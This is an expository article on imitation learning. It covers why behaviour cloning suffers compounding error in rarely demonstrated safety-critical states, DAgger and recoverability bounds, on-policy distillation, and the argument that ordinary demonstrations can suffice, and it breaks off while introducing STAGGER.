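# Safety-critical states in imitation learning: whether learners get enough expert guidance where errors compound

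## Imitation learning and the states demonstrations miss

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. Most drivers can keep a car in its lane, for example, but hardly any could write down the rule they use to steer. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe large-scale robot control as relying mainly on imitation learning, and above all on its simplest form, behaviour cloning.

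A competent expert seldom gets into trouble, so recordings of the expert contain few examples of how to recover. The learner needs those examples because it makes mistakes of its own. Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters and what to do about it.

### A car in its lane

A car that has to stay in its lane can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The *state* is everything about the car and the road that affects what happens next. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define it as the smallest set of variables that, together with the later control inputs, determines how the system will move. They suggest that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for city driving, while racing would also require variables for the tyres and suspension. An *action* is what the driver does in a state, meaning how much they steer, accelerate and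 brake. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

The *expert* is the person or program whose behaviour the learner should copy. For example, Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small driving network on recordings of the autopilot that comes with CARLA, a driving simulator. The learner can copy the expert without a written version of the expert's rule. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats the expert as an oracle, a source that supplies the right action for a state but whose inner workings are hidden.

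The *horizon*, written H, is the number of decisions in one run of the task. Kieto's network issues 20 commands a second, so H is 1,200 for a minute of driving and 72,000 for an hour.

Comparing policies requires a score. Suppose the car earns one point for every step it spends on the road. Its *return* is the total for the run. The *value function* gives, for each state, the average return from that state to the end of the run under a given policy. With 100 steps left and a perfect driver, a car in the middle of its lane has a value of 100, while a car overturned in a ditch has a value of 0.

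### Behaviour cloning and its test score

Behaviour cloning turns imitation into supervised learning, the same kind of problem as labelling photographs. An engineer records the expert's drives and cuts them into M pairs, each holding a state s and the action a that the expert took there. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Training changes those parameters, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's actions lie from the expert's. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the usual choice is the mean squared error:

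$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert a_j - \pi_\theta(s_j) \rVert^2$$

When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as left, straight or right, the loss on each pair is −ln π(a | s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The method is appealing largely because nobody has to design a reward and the learner does not have to drive during training.

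To check the result, the engineer holds back some of the recordings and measures the network's error on those. In Kieto's case, the steering was off by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. An error that low would be nearly conclusive for a photograph classifier, but it is weaker evidence for a driver because the held-back recordings also come from the expert's drives. They measure how closely the learner agrees with the expert in states the expert visits. Once the learner is driving, its own actions determine which states come next.

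*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets when it acts. According to Santana, it can start from networks too small to represent the expert's policy, too few demonstrations, chance in the environment, noisy sensors or delays in the controls. Any of these can push the car slightly off the expert's line, where there are fewer recordings and the network's next action is less reliable, and that action may push the car further off. This is *compounding error*, in which one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where further mistakes are more likely or more serious. *Coverage* is how well the expert's recorded actions represent the states the learner will meet. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, say that success in operation depends on coverage and warn that low imitation error does not guarantee success.

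*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) shows this process in a tabletop game. A network learned from human play to steer a peg around a small board. It tracked the ball and reacted when the ball changed direction. But once a collision had knocked the peg into a part of the board that the human players avoided, the network could not recover, and the peg drifted to the wall and stayed there. More data of the same kind did not narrow the gap between the network's play and the expert's, even though the share of variation in the expert's actions that the network could predict rose from 0.44 to 0.67 as the training set of synthetic play grew from 80,000 to 5 million time steps.

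A driving model's error on recorded data only loosely predicts how well it drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks and tested each one's driving in simulation. Among the better half by test score, steering error on ordinary forward-camera recordings had a correlation of only 0.39 with the rate of completed trips. Of two networks with similar errors on the recordings, one finished most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually by turning at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Average error can hide such failures because a brief, large error in a bend barely changes an average taken over hours of driving.

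The same study hints at the cause. When the test recordings also included two side cameras, each turned 30 degrees away from the road ahead, the correlation rose to 0.77. A side camera shows roughly what a car would see after it had drifted off course, so the test had begun to include states that the expert avoids. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found a still weaker link in harder traffic, comparing 82 variants of a driving network on 36 routes. The two offline measures that had done best on forward-camera recordings in 2018, with correlations of about 0.65, fell to 0.22 and 0.56. The comparison is not exact, since the newer study correlated them with a driving score that also penalises collisions and other infractions.

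Loss on held-back recordings can also be a poor guide to task success for robot arms. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained an arm to move a chess king between named squares and tested each simulated version in 1,000 trials. With 100 demonstrations, choosing the version with the lowest loss would have meant choosing one from early in training that never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the arm succeeded in 10% of trials.

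Covariate shift does not explain every such gap. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a cloned flight policy came within 0.02 metres per second of the expert's command in the median held-out frame, but cloning still failed. The paper attributes this to a "copycat shortcut". An expert's next command usually resembles the last one, so a network can score well on recordings by repeating earlier commands and largely ignoring the scene. Park and Levine also found that some robots improved while their test loss worsened. One explanation they offer is that a network that has memorised its recordings stays closer to them and so drifts less, but they have not yet tested this quantitatively.

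Thin coverage does not always lead to a crash, and a learner can sometimes recover from a state that no demonstration contains. Kieto's network drove alone on simulated roads for hours without a collision, and several times it left the lane and steered back, although its training data contained no recovery demonstrations. The closest thing to a recovery in the data was a random offset at the start of each recording, at most 0.25 metres sideways and 3 degrees of heading. These are the author's own observations, with no logged count of attempts and failures. The network also received points along the centre of the lane, computed from the simulator's map and the car's true position, which made it easier to find the way back than with a camera alone.

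### Rare, near failure, or sensitive to error

No set of recordings covers every state, so it matters which gaps are dangerous. A *critical state* is one in which a small action error greatly lowers the chance of success. It is a *safety-critical state* if failure would cause harm or breach a safety limit, as a collision would. Discussions of these states often treat three properties as one, though they don't always occur together.

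A state can be rare in the expert's demonstrations without being dangerous. In Kieto's training set, about 89% of the short driving sequences showed straight driving, and left and right turns made up 5 to 6% each. The network's error was correspondingly higher on turns, and on right turns it was about twice the error on straight road. Yet a turn at walking pace on an empty street endangers nobody. Aich and colleagues observe that real driving recordings are almost entirely uneventful. Among the events that drivers seldom meet, they list near-collisions and pedestrians who step out abruptly, but also turns and merges. An engineer who selects states only for their rarity will therefore collect many harmless ones.

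A state is near failure when little distance or time separates it from a crash. Such states can be common in demonstrations. A van driver who works in narrow streets passes within a hand's breadth of parked cars all day, and the recordings will include many of these passes. A state can also be so near failure that the action no longer makes a difference. If a car is sliding on ice towards a barrier and neither steering nor braking will change its path, demonstrations from that moment would teach the learner nothing useful. The useful demonstrations come from a few seconds earlier, when pressing the pedal more lightly would have prevented the slide.

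A state is critical when a slightly wrong action there causes a large drop in value. For example, every demonstration for the chess-playing arm includes the moment when the gripper closes on the king, so that state is not rare, and no error has occurred before it. It is still critical, because a grasp a few millimetres off the king's axis topples the piece, and in simulation toppled pieces ended about a third of all trials. It is not safety-critical, since the worst outcome is a toppled chess piece.

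An average loss ignores this difference because it counts errors of the same size equally, wherever they occur. Aich and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway that could mistakenly merge left or right. Both mistakes can take the car equally far from the recorded path, even though one lane is empty and the other has a car in it.

### One error in a hundred steps

For the lane-keeping car, much depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the learner errs with probability 0.01 at each step it takes on the road, and a run lasts 100 steps.

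In one, an error puts the car off the road for the rest of the run. The car is still on the road at step t only if it has made no error up to then, which has probability 0.99 multiplied by itself t times. Adding up the chance of being off the road at each step gives the expected number of steps lost:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right) = 100 - 99\left(1-0.99^{100}\right) \approx 37$$

More than a third of the runs contain no error. The others lose about 59 steps each, so the average over all runs is 37.

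In the other case, the car returns to its lane at the next step. Each error then loses one step, so the expected loss is 100 × 0.01, or 1 step. Under the scoring above, the value at the start of the run is about 63 points for the car that cannot return and 99 for the car that can. A test on the expert's recordings would give the two learners the same score, because they err equally often while on the road.

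The gap widens as the run gets longer. Over 1,000 steps, the car that recovers loses about 10 steps, still one in a hundred. The car that cannot recover loses about 901, because it lasts about 99 steps before its first error, however long the run, and loses every step from then on.

Better imitation reduces the loss, but the loss still grows rapidly with the horizon. With an error rate of 0.001, the car that cannot recover loses about 5 steps in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. The standard bound for behaviour cloning also grows with the square of the horizon, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this growth as the inability to get back on track after a mistake. The growth levels off only because a car cannot be off the road for more steps than the run contains.

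Most real tasks fall between the two cases, and a learner can end up in the bad one for two reasons. It may reach a state that even the expert could not recover from, such as a deep ditch beside the road, and then the only remedy is to make fewer errors near the edge. Or it may reach a state that any driver could recover from, such as a flat grass verge, and stay there only because its demonstrations never showed how to steer back. Errors add up the same way in both situations, but extra demonstrations of recovery would help only in the second.

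### Four views of the remedy

Researchers have drawn four main conclusions about what a learner needs.

One view, posed as a question in the title of *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), is that ordinary demonstrations are enough if the learner has sufficient data and fits it well. A second view is that the expert must supply the correct actions in the states the learner itself reaches. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) does this by alternating between letting the learner act and having the expert label the states it visited. A third view is that expert effort is scarce and should go to dangerous states, either by disturbing the demonstrations so that the expert has to show a recovery or by calling the expert in when the risk is high. A fourth view is that some dangers are too rare or too irreversible for any amount of expert guidance to cover, so the learner must also learn from the outcomes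 of actions.

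## The case for correcting the learner in the states it reaches

Having the expert correct the learner in the states it reaches resembles how people learn to drive. Bagnell (2015) points out in *An Invitation to Imitation* that watching someone else drive is not enough and a pupil has to take the wheel while an instructor corrects the mistakes.

Such correction takes far more expert time than recording a few drives. The first reason to do it anyway is that a small error rate can do a lot of damage.

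### From a small error rate to a large loss

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived the standard bound for behaviour cloning, which grows with the square of the horizon.

Take a task that pays between 0 and 1 point per step, and an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the share of steps in the expert's runs at which the learner would have acted differently. Now run the expert and the learner side by side from the same start and with the same luck, so that identical actions lead to identical next states. Until they first disagree, the two pass through the same states, and the learner's error rate there is the one measured on the expert's runs. If that rate is ε<sub>t</sub> at step t, the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε<sub>t</sub>.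 The chance of any disagreement during the run is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon H$$

The expert's runs give no information about what the learner does after that, so the proof assumes the worst, which is that the learner loses everything the run was worth. A run is worth at most H points. Writing J for the average return, π\* for the expert's policy and π̂ for the learner's,

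$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon H \cdot H = \varepsilon H^2$$

One factor of H is the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps that a single mistake can spoil. Bagnell suggests reading H as the time over which one mistake can keep doing damage, which may be much shorter than the whole task.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, prove the bound in much the same way. For experts who don't always take the same action in a given state, their guarantee weakens to 2√ε·H², so halving the bound requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. The error rate can be misleading for such experts. If an expert chooses at random between two equally good actions and the learner always takes the same one, they disagree half the time even though the learner performs just as well.

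No smaller bound holds in general. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) reports that Ross and Bagnell showed this with an example in which the learner's cost is (1 − εH) times the expert's cost, plus εH². A driving example with three states gives the same cost. The car starts at a junction where one turn leads to a good road and the other to a closed track, on which the car scores nothing and cannot turn back. The learner drives perfectly on the good road but takes the wrong turn with probability εH. The junction is only one of the H steps in each expert run, so the learner's average error on those runs is ε.

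With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner agrees with the expert on 99.9% of recorded steps but fails in one run out of ten. Each failure loses all 100 steps, so the average loss is 10, which equals εH². The 99.9% average agreement does not show that the junction is a critical state.

### Rare states and mistakes that last

The junction example assumes a given error rate. But a learner that had cloned a demonstration would know which way to turn, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out that behaviour cloning matches the expert on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration. A stronger argument has to show that the errors are unavoidable.

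The paper does this for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and N demonstrations. It assumes no resemblance between states, so the learner knows the expert's action in states the demonstrations visited and nothing about it in other states. The expert's rule may also change from step to step, so seeing the expert's action in a state at step 3 doesn't help the learner in the same state at step 4.

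Suppose the expert is in a given state at a given step with probability p. All N demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so it adds p(1 − p)<sup>N</sup> to the chance of meeting a state the demonstrations lack. This product is largest when p = 1/(N + 1), and even then it is below 0.37/N. The states that contribute most are therefore those that occur about once in N runs, because more common states are almost certain to be in the demonstrations and much rarer ones hardly ever come up.

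Adding up over all states gives a chance of at most about |S|/N of meeting an unseen state at any one step. Over H steps the chance is at most H times that, and if the learner never recovers, the cost is up to H points:

$$\frac{|S|}{N}\times H\times H=\frac{|S|H^2}{N}$$

With 1,000 states, runs of 100 steps and a million demonstrations, the chance is at most 0.00037 per step and 0.037 per run. If a run can lose no more than its H points, here 100, the expected loss is at most 3.7 points. A fatal collision does more harm than the trip was worth, so a measure of that harm would have to replace H, and rarer states would matter more.

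The paper then constructs a task on which every learner loses this much, up to a constant factor. Each correct action leads to a state drawn at random from the same list. One state is common and the others each have probability 1/(N + 1), so at any step the demonstrations miss more than a third of the rare states on average. Any wrong action leads to a dead end that gives no reward for the rest of the run.

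The lower bound holds even when the learner can act for N runs and ask for the expert's choice in every state it reaches. If the learner ignores the answer, it falls into the dead end and learns nothing more about the useful states during that run. Its best plan is to obey the expert throughout, which produces N ordinary demonstrations. In the worst case, then, no method of asking the expert can beat behaviour cloning. Knowing in advance how each action changes the state would help more. The paper gives a method that uses this knowledge to lower the limit by a factor of at least √H, because the learner can work out where its own mistakes lead.

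Correction in the learner's own states can therefore pay off only when those states still offer a way back.

### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's simplest remedy was to train a separate policy for each step. The expert's first actions train the first policy. That policy then takes the first step, the expert takes over, and the expert's next action trains the second policy, and so on. Each policy trains on the same mix of states it will later meet, including those that earlier policies' errors lead to. But an hour of driving with Kieto's network would require 72,000 policies.

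Labelling every possible state in advance would also be impractical. Bagnell notes that there are far too many possible camera images, and that the learner may not be able to fit them all. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, instead trains a single policy on the states it is likely to meet.

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task, with the expert taking over at random for a share β of the steps if the engineer wishes.
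3. The expert labels every state visited with the action it would take there. These labels go into the dataset and do not control the car.
4. The engineer adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert keeps a share β of control because early policies make many mistakes and reach states that a better policy would never see. But Ross and colleagues found that giving the expert control only in the first round often worked best.

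Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a case of the copycat shortcut that such labels could correct. A network that receives its own previous action as an input brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking. They argue that this is another case of covariate shift, because the expert's recordings contain few examples of a car braking for no reason. Other researchers have explained it as a confusion about causes. When the learner drives, it produces many such examples, and the expert can label each one "accelerate".

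Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger's rounds can produce a good policy, even though each new policy visits new states, which change the dataset and therefore the next policy. They treat the rounds as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy, and its loss is that policy's error on the states the policy then visits. The learner's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight and applied to all the same batches of states. In a *no-regret* method, regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

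Retraining on everything collected so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it curves upwards like a bowl around one lowest point. Each new batch is a smaller part of the collection than the last, so it moves that lowest point less and less. Write e<sub>i</sub> for the error of policy i on the states that policy i itself visits, e<sub>pool</sub> for the error of the best single policy on all the batches together, and γ<sub>N</sub> for the regret. When the learner steers alone,

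$$\min_i e_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \;=\; e_{\text{pool}}+\gamma_N$$

The first step holds because the best policy is at least as good as the average one. With enough rounds, at least one policy has an error close to e<sub>pool</sub> in the states its own driving leads to, which a low error on the expert's recordings could not guarantee.

The result depends on e<sub>pool</sub> being small. According to Bagnell, either the pooled data become too hard for the learner to fit, or one of the policies, not necessarily the last, imitates the expert well. The formal result covers linear predictors and some other simple learners. Deep networks don't meet its conditions, though Bagnell considers the method remarkably effective even when those conditions aren't met. The theory also requires many rounds, on the order of H or more.

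### What one mistake costs

An error rate in the learner's own states becomes a loss only through the cost of each error. Let Q\*<sub>h</sub>(s, a) be the average return from step h onwards if the car is in state s, takes action a, and the expert drives from then on. *Recoverability*, written μ, is the most that one wrong action can cost under those terms. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* defines it as

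$$\mu=\max_{s,\,a,\,h}\Big(Q^*_h(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*_h(s,a)\Big)_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. If the car is back in its lane one step after an error, μ is 1. If an error puts it in a ditch for good, μ can be as large as H. A small μ therefore means that mistakes are easy to repair.

The guarantee follows from handing over the wheel one step later each time. Let J<sub>t</sub> be the average return when the learner drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Then J<sub>0</sub> is the expert's return and J<sub>H</sub> is the learner's. The runs behind J<sub>t−1</sub> and J<sub>t</sub> differ only at step t, where the expert acts in one and the learner in the other. Before that step the learner drives in both, so the car is in a state that the learner's own driving produced. After it, the expert drives in both. If the two would choose the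 same action at step t, the difference is zero, and otherwise it is at most μ. With e for the learner's error rate in its own states,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(J_{t-1}-J_t\right)\le \mu\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr(\text{disagreement at step } t)=\mu e H$$

For an error rate of 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the limit is 10 steps when μ is 1, the same as the loss worked out earlier for the car that recovers. When μ is 1,000, the limit is 10,000 steps, which is uninformative because the run has only 1,000.

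*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also compares DAgger and cloning in terms of data. After n runs, DAgger's loss is at most on the order of μH·ln|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The standard analysis of cloning has H² in place of μH, but the paper disputes this gap for cloning with the logarithmic loss.

μ is a maximum, so one cliff edge is enough to make it large, even if mistakes elsewhere on the road are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues need the limit to hold only in states that the learner can reach, but that doesn't help if the learner can reach the cliff. μ also depends on what the score counts. If the score is the number of disagreements with the expert, μ is never more than 1, even for the ditch, because the learner may agree with the expert at every step after the car lands there. A guarantee on that score limits the number of disagreements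 but doesn't measure the harm they cause.

Plain DAgger gives a disagreement with the expert the same weight at the cliff as on an empty road. Bagnell describes a variant in which the learner uses estimates of how badly the rest of the task would go if the expert took over after a given action. This gives more weight to mistakes that are hard to repair, but the method may need far more computation and data.

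Recoverability also explains why some researchers call expert queries useless in the worst case while others call them necessary. In the dead-end task, the learner could copy the expert perfectly with enough demonstrations, and no wrong action can be undone. Spencer and colleagues instead consider a learner that can never match the expert exactly, perhaps because its model is too small or its sensors miss something, so more demonstrations cannot bring its errors down to zero. Those errors take it to states that the expert never visits. Cloning then cannot improve on the quadratic bound, while access to the expert can make the loss grow only in proportion to the horizon if μ is small.

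Spencer and colleagues also describe a middle case, in which the expert visits every state at least occasionally and the learner is never more than C times as likely as the expert to be in any given state. Cloning then loses at most about μCεH. They show that a good simulator can correct for the difference in states and remove the factor C, using only the existing recordings. They suspect this case is common in practice, and if so, a simulator would be more useful than an expert on call for many tasks.

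### The first experiments

The original tests of DAgger used two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human expert steered a kart at fixed speed around a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. The learner was a linear formula that computed a steering angle five times a second from a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

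Cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, which Ross and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the laps. Bagnell reports that cloning failed about three or four times per lap. SMILe, an earlier method that picks at random among the policies from successive rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, which is far fewer rounds than the theory requires.

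In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each action. Each of 20 rounds added 5,000 labelled states. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do when standing against an obstacle. DAgger's player also got stuck, but the expert labelled those states and the player learned to get out. By the end it travelled about 3,000 units per stage, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

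In the Mario experiment, letting the expert keep some control after the first round of training helped slightly. The average distance was 3,030 units when the expert's share of the steps halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert steered only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, the early rounds collected many labels for situations where Mario was stuck in the same place.

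In the handwriting task, a program read words letter by letter and could use its guess for each letter to help identify the next. Accuracy was 82% when the program ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the previous letter always correct, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, as expected when the learner's past output affects only a small part of what it sees next.

Mistakes had minor consequences in all three tasks. After a fall, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track, and Mario's death only ended the current stage. Bagnell also reports a harder test, in which a small aircraft learned to fly between the trees of a dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. It crashed largely because its field of view was narrow. It would dodge one tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next. More expert labels could do little to prevent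 these crashes, since the tree was no longer in the learner's input.

### On-policy distillation

Developers of language models use the same idea to train a small model, the student, from a larger one, the teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt and the text so far are the state, the next token is the action, and the teacher is the expert. Training the student on text the teacher wrote is behaviour cloning. If a student trained this way makes a mistake early in a long calculation, it has to continue from text unlike any the teacher would have written.

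In *on-policy distillation*, the student model generates the text. At each position, the teacher model computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher therefore labels the states that the student reaches, including those that follow a mistake.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) compares two ways to improve a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on teacher-written text. The model began at 55.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher labels text the student writes, raised this to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its results, raised it to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Distillation therefore gave a better result with about a tenth of the computing. The comparison does not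 show how much of the gain came from labelling the student's own text, because it does not include a model trained on more teacher-written text with the same amount of computing.

Language models are also an easy setting for this kind of training, because a bad paragraph written during training hurts nobody and the teacher can label thousands of positions without getting tired.

### Danger and bad labels

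On a real road, DAgger has to drive the car into a state before the expert can label it. The early policies that do this driving are the least reliable because they are trained on little data. The danger is easiest to justify in states where the expert can still show how to recover, which is possible from a grass verge but not from a deep ditch.

A larger β lowers the risk by having the expert act more often, but those steps are chosen at random and may not fall at the dangerous moments. Later variants let a human or a monitoring program take over when the risk is high. A simulator avoids the physical danger, but it must reproduce the states that matter.

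The quality of the labels is a separate problem. DAgger's guarantee assumes that each label is what the expert would do in that state. Spencer and colleagues object that people find this hard because they have to answer quickly and without feeling the effect of their actions. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, sees how the car responds, and adjusts. When the learner is in control, the driver's wheel is disconnected, so the car doesn't respond to it. The driver may then turn the wheel further, and the recorded angle is larger than the one they would have used if they were controlling the car.

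The driver's reaction delay adds to the error. Kieto's network issues 20 commands a second, so a driver who reacts a quarter of a second late attaches each answer to a state five steps after the one that prompted it. This hardly matters on a straight road, but near an obstacle the right action can change completely within five steps, so the labels are likely to be worst where the learner most needs them. A planning program like the Mario expert avoids both problems because it can pause the game and compute an answer for the exact state.

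## The case that ordinary demonstrations are enough

The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning comes from adding up errors one step at a time. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, replaces it with a bound that treats each run as a whole. Under the paper's assumptions, cloning needs no more demonstrations than DAgger, and no method that queries the expert can do much better in the worst case.

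### Counting runs instead of steps

Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner picks its policy from a finite list Π. Most of the dispute depends on a further assumption, *realizability*, which is that Π includes the expert's policy. The learner watches n demonstrations and keeps a policy that agrees with every recorded action.

That policy may still be wrong in states the recordings missed. If a policy would disagree with the expert somewhere in a share p of the expert's runs, it passes the test only if none of the n demonstrations contains a disagreement. The probability of this is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−pn</sup>. With |Π| policies on the list, the chance that any policy this bad passes is at most |Π|e<sup>−pn</sup>, which becomes small once p is somewhat larger than ln|Π|/n. The learner's policy therefore almost certainly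 disagrees with the expert in no more than about ln|Π|/n of runs.

As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the expert and the learner pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the share of runs with a disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. If a run is worth at most R points, then, with constants dropped,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; R\cdot\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

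If each run has 1,000 steps worth one point each, then R = H = 1,000. With 1,000 demonstrations and ln|Π| = 10, or about 22,000 policies, the learner leaves the expert's path in about 1% of runs and loses about 10 points per run on average. The older calculation gives a loss of H² × 10/1,000, or 10,000 points, which is ten times what a run is worth.

The older proof has an extra factor of H because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner's error rate per step can be as high as 1%, but only if it errs at every step of one run in a hundred. The proof multiplies that rate by H to get the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert during a run. The multiplication is accurate only when the errors fall in different runs. Here they are all in the same 1% of runs, so the chance of a disagreement is still 1%.

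Including the paper's constants and allowing a 5% chance of an unlucky set of demonstrations raises the limit in this example from 10 points to about 110.

### What the logarithmic loss measures

A neural network rarely agrees with every recorded action, so training needs a loss that measures how close it comes. The logarithmic loss can do this for a whole run. The probability that the network would choose the expert's action at every step of a recorded run is the product of its probabilities at each step. The summed loss L is minus the logarithm of that product, so the probability that the network would depart from the expert somewhere in the run is exactly 1 − e<sup>−L</sup>.

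In the earlier junction example, the learner's loss is about 0.105 at the junction and zero elsewhere, so the total for the run is also about 0.105. That total gives a failure rate of 1 − e<sup>−0.105</sup>, or about 10%, which is not visible in the 99.9% average agreement.

The full proof uses the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, because a single probability of zero makes the logarithmic loss infinite. The proof also shows that if imperfect training leaves the network's summed loss per run ε above the lowest possible, the expected return falls by only about a further Rε.

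### Shared parameters, sparse rewards and random experts

The bound is useful only if ln|Π| stays modest as runs get longer. It can under *parameter sharing*, where one set of parameters chooses the action at every step, as in nearly all practical networks. If each of the 1,000 steps had its own rule, and each rule added 10 to ln|Π|, the total would be 10,000 and the limit would return to 10,000 points. This is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which allowed the expert's rule to change from step to step, found quadratic growth.

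With shared parameters, the horizon matters only through the reward. In the *dense* case above, every step can earn a point, so R and the loss both grow with H. In a *sparse* case, a run might earn one point for reaching the destination and nothing otherwise. Then R is 1, and the limit in the example is 0.01 points regardless of the horizon.

Experts who vary their actions are harder to copy. The loss then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations, and the worst-case limit in the dense example rises from 10 points to R√(ln|Π|/n), or 100 points. This limit falls to roughly 26 points if no single action can raise or lower the return by more than 5 points compared with the expert's average choice. The paper proves that interaction cannot improve on the square-root rate in general.

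### Why interaction cannot help in general

For deterministic experts, the paper constructs a task with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses on the order of H/n points. This holds even if the learner can question the expert during its own runs, knows how each action changes the state, and can recover from any mistake with a loss of one point (recoverability μ = 1).

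For example, suppose that a learner is being trained to drive, that one run in n takes place in fog and the rest in clear weather, and that the learner doesn't know which headlight setting the expert uses in fog. With probability about 0.37, all n training runs are clear and the learner has to guess. A wrong guess loses one point at each of the H steps of a foggy run, so the expected loss is about 0.37 × ½ × H/n, or 0.18H/n. Having the expert in the car during training does not help, because the learner's actions don't cause the fog.

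DAgger's advantage is in states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes. A danger that arises by chance, whoever is driving, is as rare in the learner's runs as in the expert's.

The same paper gives examples where interaction does help, but describes them as somewhat contrived. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the next step. DAgger can learn the correction from a few runs without learning the pattern, whereas a learner with only recordings has to learn the pattern. In another, one state reveals which policy the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits that state needs very few runs, but DAgger gains nothing because it does not deliberately visit it.

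### Experiments with longer runs

The paper tests its theory with networks trained to copy other networks of the same design, which guarantees realizability. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns points for moving forward, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Runs lasted from 50 to 500 steps and were scored so that the expert averaged 1 at every length. For a given number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall from the expert's score stayed about the same in Walker2d as runs got longer. In BeamRider it shrank slightly, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more labelled states.

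The language task gave a different result. A small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew with the number of symbols it had to write. The paper attributes this to the task becoming more complex, and cites as evidence that the expert network's weights also grew. Both effects were milder in a simple driving game with obstacles. The theory therefore does not guarantee that longer tasks are as easy to learn as short ones, because a longer task may need a larger ln|Π|.

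In one training run on Walker2d, the logarithmic loss on held-out recordings tracked the robot's reward closely. When training used squared error instead, policies with similar test errors earned quite different rewards. The choice of loss may therefore partly explain why test error correlated only weakly with driving performance in the earlier studies, although those networks faced much more varied scenes.

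Spencer and colleagues had already questioned whether benchmarks like Walker2d can reveal compounding error. They cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. The cloned walker scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496, and on nearly every task the clone's score was within the expert's range of variation. They concluded that the benchmarks are too easy to represent real robotics, where the learner often cannot represent the expert's policy. The Walker2d result confirms the theory where its assumptions hold, but it cannot show how often they hold elsewhere.

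### Paying for each label

The lower bound is on the number of runs, so a 1,000-state run counts once whether the expert labels one state or all of them. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count labelled states instead. They keep the assumption that the learner can represent a consistent expert, but they count each interactive label as C labels from ordinary demonstrations.

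Their method, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per run:

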